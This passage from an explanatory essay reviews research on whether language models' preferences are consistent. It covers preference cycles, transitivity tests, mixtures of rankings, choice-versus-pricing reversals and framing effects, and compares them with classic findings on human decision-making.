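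The best reply to the sceptics comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five frontier models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. They asked about all 2,556 pairs, balancing which recipient came first, and separately asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models could also rank the recipients alphabetically when asked, and that ranking was unrelated to their preferences.

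The preferences also predicted advice in separate conversations. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the rankings correlated with the models' stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. It would be hard to explain why different questions produced similar rankings if every answer were a product of one format.

The models often refused to answer, so Slama and colleagues made them begin with a statement of compliance and acknowledged in the pairwise donation question that the choice was subjective. The rankings therefore partly describe answers that the models would normally withhold. Preferences had little consistent effect on how well the models worked. Two models did slightly better on reading questions when told that correct answers would earn money for an entity they preferred, but the researchers found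 no effect on longer tasks with tools.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With a correlation of 0.91 across 36 entities, an entity's positions in the two rankings still typically differ by about four places. A model can reliably place one entity near the top and another near the bottom, and still reverse its preference between two that are close together.

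## Cycles that remain when order is held fixed

A ranking can predict most of a model's choices even when some form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If order were the only cause of reversals, cycles should disappear once an experimenter keeps the order and wording of the questions the same.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. In four separate tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

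### Strong stochastic transitivity

A model's answers vary between runs, so the researchers needed to know how much inconsistency noise alone could explain. They used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write P(X, Y) for the share of the time that a model chooses X over Y. If P(X, Y) and P(Y, Z) are both at least one half, the condition requires that

P(X, Z) ≥ max(P(X, Y), P(Y, Z)).

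Suppose an agent chooses hotel B over A 70% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. If noise explains the exceptions, then B is better than A and A is better than C. The gap between B and C is the widest of the three, so noise should reverse that choice least often, and the agent must choose B over C at least 80% of the time.

If the agent chooses B over C only 65% of the time, it falls 15 points short of 80%, but its majority choices still fit the ranking B, A, C. At 40%, it falls 40 points short, and its majority choices form a cycle.

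Chawla and colleagues averaged this shortfall over all sets of three items. Some shortfall will occur by chance, so they simulated how much to expect. They calculated each item's average share of wins and fitted a curve that predicted the win rate between two items from the gap between their averages. The curve could have any shape as long as a bigger gap never gave a lower win rate. They then used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial datasets. For nearly every model and task, the real shortfall was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

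They repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall still exceeded the simulated average in all 27 pairs of model and task they reported. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, with a median of about 3 points. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to how serious the inconsistency is, since even Qwen's 0.02-point excess was significant.

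Some of the violations were full cycles. When the researchers pooled all the conditions, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

### What the test can't rule out

Keeping the order fixed doesn't remove position bias, and the bias can create a cycle by itself. Suppose the agent that gives A a utility of 7, B 9 and C 4 adds 4 to whichever hotel comes first. The experimenter always lists C before A, and A before B.

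| Hotels in the order shown | Scores with the bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| C, A | 8 and 7 | C |
| A, B | 11 and 9 | A |
| C, B | 8 and 9 | B |

The agent has one ranking and no noise, but its choices form a cycle because C always gets the bonus, B never does, and A gets it only against B. Chawla and colleagues' fixed conditions had this structure, with the same item in each pair always coming first.

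Pooling both orders solves this problem if the bonus is constant. The main test pooled both orders and still found violations, so a constant bonus can't explain all of them. But that test also pooled the four wordings, and a model might rank the items differently under each. In principle, wording could cause the violations in the main test, and position could cause those in the fixed-order test. A cleaner test would balance the order within a single wording, though a position bonus that depended on the items could still produce violations.

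The test also assumes that noise affects every item equally. Mazeika and colleagues' model of a single utility scale allows some outcomes' utilities to vary more than others, which can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the utilities of A and B average 7 and 9, each with a variance of 2, while C averages 4 with a variance of 98. Under their formula, B beats A 84% of the time but beats C only 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires B to beat C at least 84% of the time, so the agent falls 15 points short even though its average utilities never change.

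Unequal noise of this kind can't produce a full cycle, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Full cycles such as GPT-OSS's are therefore better evidence against a single ranking than the average shortfall is. But a model may misread a particular pair the same way every time, and repeating the question won't average out that error.

### Three rankings that combine into a cycle

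Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each internally consistent, and that different answers draw on different rankings. Language models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and developers then train them further on feedback from many raters. The researchers call the result a "parliament of thoughts". They mean that the models choose as if they had several rankings, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

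The idea comes from voting theory. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that a group can have cyclic preferences even when every voter has a consistent ranking, and Condorcet later formalized the paradox. The three hotels can form such a cycle if one ranking is by price, another by walking distance and another by guest rating.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
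| Walk to the venue | B | C | A |
| Guest rating | C | A | B |

Suppose the agent picks one of these rankings at random for each comparison, with equal chances. Like the earlier agent that picks whichever hotel is better on two of the three criteria, it favors A over B, B over C and C over A, but it makes each choice only two thirds of the time. Its majority choices therefore form a cycle even though it follows a consistent ranking in every comparison.

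Fitting a single utility to each hotel would hide the cycle. Each hotel wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three average 50% and get the same utility. The agent would look indifferent, although it has a strict preference every time it chooses.

In Chawla and colleagues' model, each answer comes about in two steps:

1. The language model draws one of up to five rankings. Ranking k has probability π_k.
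2. With probability α_k, it then picks an option at random. Otherwise it compares the options' scores in ranking k, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring option more likely to win.

The random picks are there because language models often refuse hard choices or state that they are choosing at random. Adding up over the rankings, the chance of choosing i over j is

P(i, j) = Σ π_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)],

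where θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k and σ is the logistic function. This differs from the chooser described by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, who applies a particular ranking to each group of options. Here chance selects the ranking, whatever the options are.

### How many rankings the models needed

A fit may give nearly all the weight to one ranking and very little to the others, so counting the rankings would be misleading. Chawla and colleagues instead report an effective number,

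exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k).

Two equally likely rankings give a value of 2, while two rankings weighted 90% and 10% give about 1.4. In the table, "uncertain" marks fits where the estimation procedure had not converged properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 (uncertain) | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
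| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 (uncertain) | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 (uncertain) | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 (uncertain) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest figures are close to the limit of five, so the fit may have used every ranking it could. The method recovered up to four rankings well on artificial data with a known answer, but did worse with five.

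Extra rankings always help a model fit the data it has already seen, so the researchers also tested predictions on new pairs. They held out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and repeated this until they had held out every pair once. The mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and city populations, so OLMo's 4.86 rankings of cities are weaker evidence than they look.

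A mixture of rankings also can't explain all the violations. In eight cases in the table, the fit gave a single ranking, but strong stochastic transitivity still failed. OLMo's choices between isotopes had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 points, and an effective number of 1.00. Something other than a mixture must have caused that inconsistency, perhaps position bias or repeated errors on particular pairs.

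### From several rankings to several values

The case for treating different rankings as different values is strongest for the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture to people's choices in the Moral Machine experiment, the source of the dilemmas. In the main ranking, with 59% of the weight, children and pregnant women had priority for protection. In another, with 26%, doctors, executives and people who crossed the road legally did. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the main one, with a correlation of 0.68.

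Other rankings were harder to interpret. One of Gemma 3 12B's rankings favored sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller, which fits neither human pattern. The fitting procedure finds sets of scores that predict choices well, but people have to decide whether those scores express a value.

It took 4.08 rankings to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about isotope half-lives, even though these are a matter of fact and not of values. On the city task, the model placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, about third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors concentrate on certain items.

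The researchers attribute several rankings to different values in the moral task and to confusion in the factual tasks. The subject matter makes this a reasonable guess, but the fitted model looks the same either way. An agent that sometimes misread C's $160 a night as the price of two nights would also appear to have two rankings of the hotels, even though it always wanted the same things. The researchers acknowledge that their rankings have not been independently validated, and suggest checking them against the AI models' written reasoning or internal activations.

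### When the pair determines which attribute counts

A cycle can also come from a single fixed rule that uses different attributes for different pairs. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) describes such a rule, proposed by Tversky (1969), in which the choice depends on the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and on a less important attribute otherwise.

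Tversky studied this with gambles like these three:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| F | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| G | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| H | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Suppose someone choosing between gambles cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of 3/24 or less. The chances for F and G differ by only 2/24, so she picks F for its larger prize. She picks G over H for the same reason. But the chances for F and H differ by 4/24, so she picks H over F because it offers the better chance. Her choices form a cycle without any noise, change of order or switch between rankings. Tversky found evidence of such cycles in people, though later experiments have not given conclusive support.

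This rule and the mixture predict cycles of different strengths. Any strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The win rates around a cycle produced by a mixture therefore can't add up to more than two:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

The three equally likely hotel rankings reach this limit, with a probability of two thirds for each comparison. Tversky's rule gives a total of 3, because each choice is certain. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each, the total would be 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could explain it.

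Running this test at temperature zero can make a weak cycle look certain, because a model that would choose A over B two thirds of the time at a normal temperature may choose A every time at zero.

Chawla and colleagues mention comparison by several attributes as a possible cause of cycles, but they tested their mixture only against single rankings. The mixture's better predictions are evidence that one ranking is not enough, but they don't show whether a rule like Tversky's would do as well. This matters for whether reversals come from different values, since a person who follows Tversky's rule cares about the same two things throughout, and her choices conflict because of how she compares the options.

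### Improving one option step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for inconsistency by gradually improving one option, which extends the small-improvement test from one step to several. For example, a bigger discount on hotel A should never make an agent less likely to choose it.

The researchers took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a sequence of seven. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each at temperature zero, with half the trials in each order. On average, in 59.5% of the sequences, the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

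| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, which complicates Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent.

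When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. *Incoherent Values?*, a presentation from the researchers' lab, MINT, describes how GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared ten minutes of human happiness with saving an alligator's life. It chose the happiness less often when the person was described as "happy" than when the happiness was described as "mild" and "low-key". The happiness option's win rate fell again when the feeling rose from the best the person had ever felt to something even more intense.

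A fall in the win rate is often not a cycle, although MINT presents this kind of result as one. If an improvement lowers the win rate from 90% to 85%, the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. A full cycle requires the rate to drop from above 50% to below it. The share of sequences that failed the test, 40%, therefore does not measure how often the models had cyclic preferences.

Order may also contribute to the failures. At temperature zero, ten repetitions of a question usually give the same answer, so many win rates will be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A fall from 100% to 50% can mean that the less attractive version won in both orders and the more attractive version won in only one. Balancing the orders can't cancel a position bonus that changes with the option's wording.

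A model can also pass the test without responding to the improvements. If it always chooses the alternative, the win rate stays at zero, so it never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but with reasoning on, its win rates showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any model tested.

The improvements are another source of doubt. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and the result was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 original sequences. Ajayi and colleagues kept those sequences unless they failed another check. If a step also changed something else, a model could reasonably like the new version less in some comparisons.

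Ajayi and colleagues found more failures on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and argue that random noise would have spread failures evenly across subjects. But noise could spread them unevenly, because it reverses close choices more often than easy ones. The comparison also rests on only eight outcomes: one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

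### Why ten Llama models looked consistent

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found far fewer violations. They gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's. Each model compared every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of writing the chances and prizes. Together, the models made 60,000 choices.

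The researchers combined the two orders and ran 600 tests. Half tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that majority choices fit a ranking, and half tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices. They found substantial evidence of a violation in 11 tests, one of the first kind and ten of the second. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of these, and all 11 came from models with extra training to converse or follow instructions.

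Much of the difference between Song and colleagues' results and those of Chawla and colleagues comes from the standard used for transitivity. An agent that chooses B over A 70% of the time, A over C 80% and B over C 55% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but falls 25 points short of the strong version, which requires it to choose B over C at least 80% of the time. Song and colleagues also count a mixture of rankings as a form of transitivity, while Chawla and colleagues treat the need for a mixture as evidence against a single ranking. A mixture fitted best in most of the Llama tests, so finding few violations doesn't mean each model had a single ranking.

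The evidence for a violation also had to be fairly strong. Each test compared how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one fitted the data, and counted as a violation only if the unrestricted model did at least about three times better. Less decisive results were inconclusive, so the other 589 tests did not all support transitivity.

Position bias could also have made the Llama models look more consistent. If a model always picks the first gamble, each gamble in a pair is chosen 50% of the time when the two orders are combined. These rates violate neither kind of transitivity, even though the gambles didn't affect the choices. They also fit a mixture of rankings, since two opposite rankings, each equally likely, would produce the same rates. Kireyev found that Llama 3 8B usually picked the first of two hotels, so this is a realistic concern for small models.

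The tasks differed too. A set of five gambles contains only ten groups of three, while Chawla and colleagues' 50 items contain 19,600. The gambles varied in just two numbers, so a model could be perfectly consistent by always taking the larger prize. In the moral dilemmas, which varied in age, profession, whether someone was crossing legally and other features, a model had no such simple rule to follow.

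## Choosing, pricing and the framing of a question

A model can produce a preference cycle while answering the same kind of question every time. Changing the kind of answer requested can also cause a reversal, even if the options and their order stay fixed. For example, an agent may choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

### The safer bet and the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic found this pattern in people by showing them pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, use a typical pair: a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50. Both pay about $4.47 on average. People first chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Those who chose the safer bet often put the higher price on the riskier one. Grether and Plott brought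 the effect to economists' attention in 1979.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the odds, while someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. If so, the reversal is partly an order effect within a single judgment, because the person pricing the bet considers the prize before the odds.

Another possibility is that people's preferences form a cycle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated this from mispricing by adding a sure amount of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The experimenter then asks her to choose between $5 and each bet in turn.

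| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $5 | Her choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the riskier bet |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $5 | Safer bet | She did both |

In the first row, her prices agree with her choices between each bet and the cash, so her choices must be inconsistent with each other. In the other rows, her choices fit a single ranking and at least one price is wrong. Only about a tenth of the reversals were cycles, and about two thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone. The rest involved underpricing the safer bet.

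Some economists had suspected that the payment scheme caused the reversals. Experimenters often used a lottery to decide whether participants had to trade at the prices they named, which might give people who violate independence, a standard axiom about lotteries, a reason to misstate those prices. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the payment scheme couldn't adequately explain the reversals either. They proposed that people give the prize more weight when they name a price than when they choose, because the prize and the price are both in dollars.

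It is debatable whether such a change in weights counts as a change in values. The person cares about both the prize and the odds throughout, but how much each matters depends on the question. In Salant and Rubinstein's terms, each response format could be a frame with its own ranking of the options.

### How noise can look like a reversal

Before looking for such an explanation, a researcher has to rule out noise. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet, chooses it 90% of the time and prices it higher 60% of the time. Her choices and prices will often conflict, even though both favor the safer bet most of the time, because her prices are noisier.

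Noise can even reverse the majority in a group. Suppose 60% prefer the safer bet and 40% the riskier one.

| | Choose the safer bet | Price the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the safer bet (60%) | 90% | 55% |
| People who prefer the riskier bet (40%) | 40% | 5% |
| Whole group | 70% | 35% |

As a group, people choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, although each person favors the same bet in both tasks more often than not.

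O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce. They applied the result to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In about 70% to 80% of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But even under their strongest assumptions about noise, the researchers could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones.

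That is weaker support for stable preferences than it may seem, because this test often misses real instability. The recent papers recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test that rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, so the data showed no general tendency in the classic direction. The more powerful test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so a rejection could instead mean that this assumption is wrong.

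If Chawla and colleagues are right that a language model draws on several rankings, even repeated runs of a single model resemble answers from different people. A change in the majority answer then doesn't prove that any one ranking changed.

### Language models choosing and pricing bets

A recent online experiment gave the classic test to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experimenter registered the plan in advance but describes the paper as a work in progress. The models chose between the bets in 28 pairs and, in separate requests, named a selling price for each bet. To limit position bias, the experimenter listed each bet in a pair first half the time.

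Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the chance that the safer bet gets the higher price, with equal prices split evenly. If we draw a choice and a pair of prices at random, the chance that they disagree is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

For example, if c is 0.8 and v is 0.35, the choice and the prices disagree 59% of the time. This rate can be high without any reversal. If a model chooses at random and prices at random, c and v are both 0.5 and the rate is 50%.

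A second measure is the gap between c and v, which is the lowest possible rate of disagreement however the answers are paired up. In the example, it is 45%. The table shows the averages for the main version of the questions, with each model's reasoning set to its lowest and highest levels.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
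| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement between choices and prices was in the classic direction, which random answers alone would not produce. Reasoning lowered the overall rate by 17.7 points but the smallest possible rate by only 7.1 points, so much of the improvement came from answers becoming less random. Even with reasoning, choices and prices disagreed for many bets. The models were seldom inconsistent when one bet was clearly better than the other, so a general failure to understand the bets is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

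Even the smallest possible rate doesn't measure how often a model's majority choice and typical prices favored different bets. A model with c at 0.9 and v at 0.6 has a gap of 30 points, but both figures favor the safer bet. The experimenter notes that the highest reasoning settings also gave answers about ten times as long on average, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the improvement. Each request was separate, and a model that could see its earlier choice might have named prices to match it.

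### Two tests on flights, apartments and hotels

People rarely ask an agent to price a gamble, but they may well ask what a hotel is worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of customers and asked them to make such valuations in dollars. One customer mainly wanted a low fare and would accept a less convenient flight to get it. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times.

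Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for one item. Others described two priced offers and asked how much the second offer's price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer is better, since it could cost more and still be as good as the first.

Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $150 for hotel A and $200 for hotel B. At their listed prices of $100 and $130, A leaves her $50 better off and B leaves her $70 better off. B is therefore ahead by $20:

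(200 − 130) − (150 − 100) = 20.

A consistent model should also answer $20 when asked to compare the two offers directly. If it answers −$10, the separate prices favor B but the direct comparison favors A.

The other test compares a direct answer with a chain of comparisons. If C is $15 worse than A, and B is $35 better than C, then B must be $20 better than A. The table shows how often each test found a statistically clear mismatch, and how often the two methods clearly favored different offers.

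| Model | Chain: mismatch | Chain: reversal | Separate prices: mismatch | Separate prices: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

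In this experiment, all six models were less consistent between choosing and pricing than between direct and chained comparisons. Across the six, the preferred offer changed in 19 of 288 comparisons when the models priced the offers separately, and in 7 of 576 when they compared them through a chain.

But the models answered each step of the route as a separate question, without seeing their earlier answers. The chain test therefore shows whether the steps add up. It can't show whether an agent that inspects A, then C, then B would choose a different hotel from one that goes straight from A to B. Xiao and Yu's search experiments are better evidence on that.

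A constant bias towards one position can't explain the whole pattern either. Suppose a model always overstates the second offer's advantage by $10. The direct comparison is then $10 too high and a chain of two comparisons is $20 too high, so they disagree by $10. The separate prices have no such bias, so the direct comparison also disagrees with them by $10. The bias would cause equally large disagreements in both tests, but the disagreements were generally larger with separate prices.

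Ford and colleagues also split four changes, such as a longer flight, into smaller and smaller steps. If every comparison had the same bias, a chain of 16 steps should disagree with the direct comparison 15 times as much as a chain of two. For five of the six models, the average disagreement rose only two- to fivefold. For GPT-OSS, for example, it rose from 8.3% of the offers' average price to 36.2%. So any bias must have shrunk as the steps got smaller, though four examples can't establish a general rule.

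### Large errors and few reversals

Ford and colleagues measured the errors in dollars by finding the utilities that best fit each model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. For Claude Opus 4.8, this was about $17 for flights and $109 for hotels.

The hotel questions combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000 a night, which produced unusual offers such as a half-star room for $1,000. The large errors seldom changed which hotel ranked higher, probably because many of the hotels were far apart in value. Across all six models, comparing separate prices with direct answers produced only one clear reversal for hotels, but 12 for flights and six for apartments. An agent can therefore badly misjudge how much better one option is and still choose the same option under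 both methods.

Some mismatches could also come from an assumption in the test. Ford and colleagues treat each offer's utility as its worth in dollars minus its price, which leaves out strict budgets. A customer with only $150 to spend might name $150 as the most she would pay for either hotel A or hotel B, even if she would much prefer B at the same price. The separate prices would make the hotels look equally good, although her preferences are consistent.

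The models were also estimating what a customer would pay, so their answers needn't reflect any values of their own. Since the description of the customer stayed the same across questions, the simplest explanation for a reversal is that the model used it differently in each type of question, perhaps by guessing a normal market price when it had to value one item alone.

### When options are hard to compare

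Shubatt and Yang offer an explanation in which a person's preferences stay the same throughout. People find it hard to weigh an advantage on one attribute against a disadvantage on another, and some comparisons require much more of this than others. They measure the ease of comparing two options by the ratio

difference in overall value / sum of the differences on each attribute.

Suppose hotel B's shorter walk is worth $40 to a guest and B costs $30 more than A. If nothing else matters to her, B is better by $10, but the differences add up to $70, so the ratio is 1/7. A $10 discount on the same room is also a gain of $10, but nothing offsets it, so the ratio is 1. The gains are equal, but the guest should make many more mistakes when comparing A and B.

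In an experiment with phone plans with different fees, people gave conflicting answers to a repeated question about 5% of the time when one plan was close to being better in every respect. The rate was more than four times as high for the plans that were hardest to compare. The pattern was much the same when Shubatt and Yang held the difference in value constant, so closeness in value alone doesn't explain it.

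For bets, they apply the same idea to the distribution of payoffs. The table shows the ratio for the two earlier bets, assuming utility is proportional to money.

| Bet | Compared with $3.50 for sure | Compared with a 15% chance of $24 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% chance of $4.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 19% chance of $23.50 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The safer bet is easy to compare with cash because it is nearly a sure payment, while the riskier bet is hard to compare with cash but easy to compare with another long shot.

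Researchers often find someone's price for a bet by asking her to choose between the bet and each amount on a list. In Shubatt and Yang's model, someone who is unsure where on the list the bet belongs tends to place it near the middle. The list for the riskier bet runs from $0 to $23.50, so uncertainty raises its price towards $11.75. The middle of the list for the safer bet is only about $2.38, and she is less unsure where that bet belongs. She can therefore prefer the safer bet and still name a higher price for the riskier one.

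If so, asking for values in a different unit should remove the reversal. Shubatt and Yang asked some participants what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. In direct choices, people favored the safer bets. They valued the riskier bets higher on average in money, but valued the safer ones higher in chances of winning $24. The pattern was similar for delayed payments. People preferred $8.25 in 30 days to $27 in 750 days but tended to value the later payment more highly in today's money. The reversal disappeared when they gave their valuations as delays.

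Tversky and colleagues' explanation can account for the same results. If people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer, they should give more weight to the odds when the answer is a probability. Participants' ratings of their own uncertainty favor Shubatt and Yang's account. People were 56% more uncertain about the riskier bets than the safer ones when they valued them in money, and 16% less uncertain when they valued them in chances of winning. However, the link between people's uncertainty and how often they reversed their preferences was only borderline significant for bets.

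Difficult comparisons can also explain why adding an option affects a choice. Suppose a guest can't tell whether hotel A or hotel B is better, and a fourth hotel appears that is just like B but costs $10 more. She can see at once that B is better than the new hotel, but can't easily tell whether A is. In Shubatt and Yang's model, this slight evidence in B's favor makes her more likely to choose B over A, although her preferences haven't changed.

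The same kind of pull might affect a language model when it has to name a price. Ford and colleagues asked for a single number without showing a list, so the model had no visible middle to settle on. An unsure model might still fall back on a typical price for a hotel room, but their experiment didn't test this.

### General principles and concrete choices

Questions can also vary in how abstract they are. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 23 general principles, then gave them concrete choices on the same themes. For each principle, they compared how often a model endorsed it in ten differently worded general questions with how often its concrete choices followed it. The gap averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. They left Claude out of the comparison because it took a neutral position on about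 84% of the general questions.

Some of these gaps are not preference reversals. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the principle. But someone could consistently accept killing one person to save five and reject killing two, because these are different options.

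Another example is closer to a reversal because only the people's names changed. GPT-4.1 first took the role of Peter, who was attractive and earned $80,000 a year, and chose a very attractive partner who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. In the role of Kate, who had the same looks and income, it chose the richer partner. Both questions listed the richer partner first, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain the switch. The model may have been predicting what a typical man or woman would choose. If so, its answers reflect a stereotype about other people rather than two sets of values of its own.

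When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain Kate's choice, its explanation included financial stability and compatibility but not gender. A model's explanation can therefore leave out the detail that changed its answer.

The researchers also report a higher KL divergence for GPT-4.1 than for Gemini, which they take as a sign of deeper changes in GPT-4.1's internal reasoning. But they calculate it from the same answers as the percentage gap, so neither figure measures what happened inside the model. KL divergence also gives more weight to some gaps than to others. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If the percentages are swapped, it is 0.37, although the gap is 40 points in both cases.

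### The order of reasons

Gu and colleagues suggest that the context of a question determines which principle a model applies. Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) proposed in *Aspects of Endowment*, goes further by tracing some framing effects in people to the order in which reasons come to mind.

Query theory is an explanation of the endowment effect. People who own a coffee mug typically ask at least twice as much to give it up as people choosing between the same mug and cash need to be offered to take the cash. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. According to query theory, people instead work out a value by asking themselves a series of questions, and the order differs between the two groups. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug and then of reasons to take the money, while choosers start with the money.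 Under this theory, recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, so the first set has more influence.

To test this, the researchers had participants list their reasons in a fixed order. When owners first listed reasons for taking the money and choosers first listed reasons for taking the mug, the endowment effect disappeared. Changing the order of the reasons also produced a similar gap in valuations among people who didn't own a mug.

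If query theory is right, a framing effect can be an order effect even when the options stay in the same order, because the effect depends on the order in which the agent considers its reasons. Shuffling the hotels therefore wouldn't remove it. Two agents could have the same values and think of all the same reasons, yet one might keep hotel A because it first considers what it would lose by canceling, while the other might book hotel B because it first considers what it would gain by switching.

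The idea is plausible for language models that reason in writing, because each new reason depends partly on the text before it. The mechanism would have to differ from the one in people, because a model's earlier reasons stay in the prompt and don't fade from memory. Those earlier reasons might instead make the model more likely to write further reasons on the same side.

No one seems to have published a direct test of query theory on language models. The closest results concern the order of options or documents, and they don't show whether reversing the order of the reasons would remove a framing effect. Reading a model's explanations wouldn't settle the question either, since GPT-4.1 left gender out of its explanation of Kate's choice.

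### Reversals copied from people

Language models may also reverse their preferences because their training data describes people doing so. Psychologists and economists have written for decades about people who choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and a model could reproduce this pattern without weighing the prize and the odds as people do.

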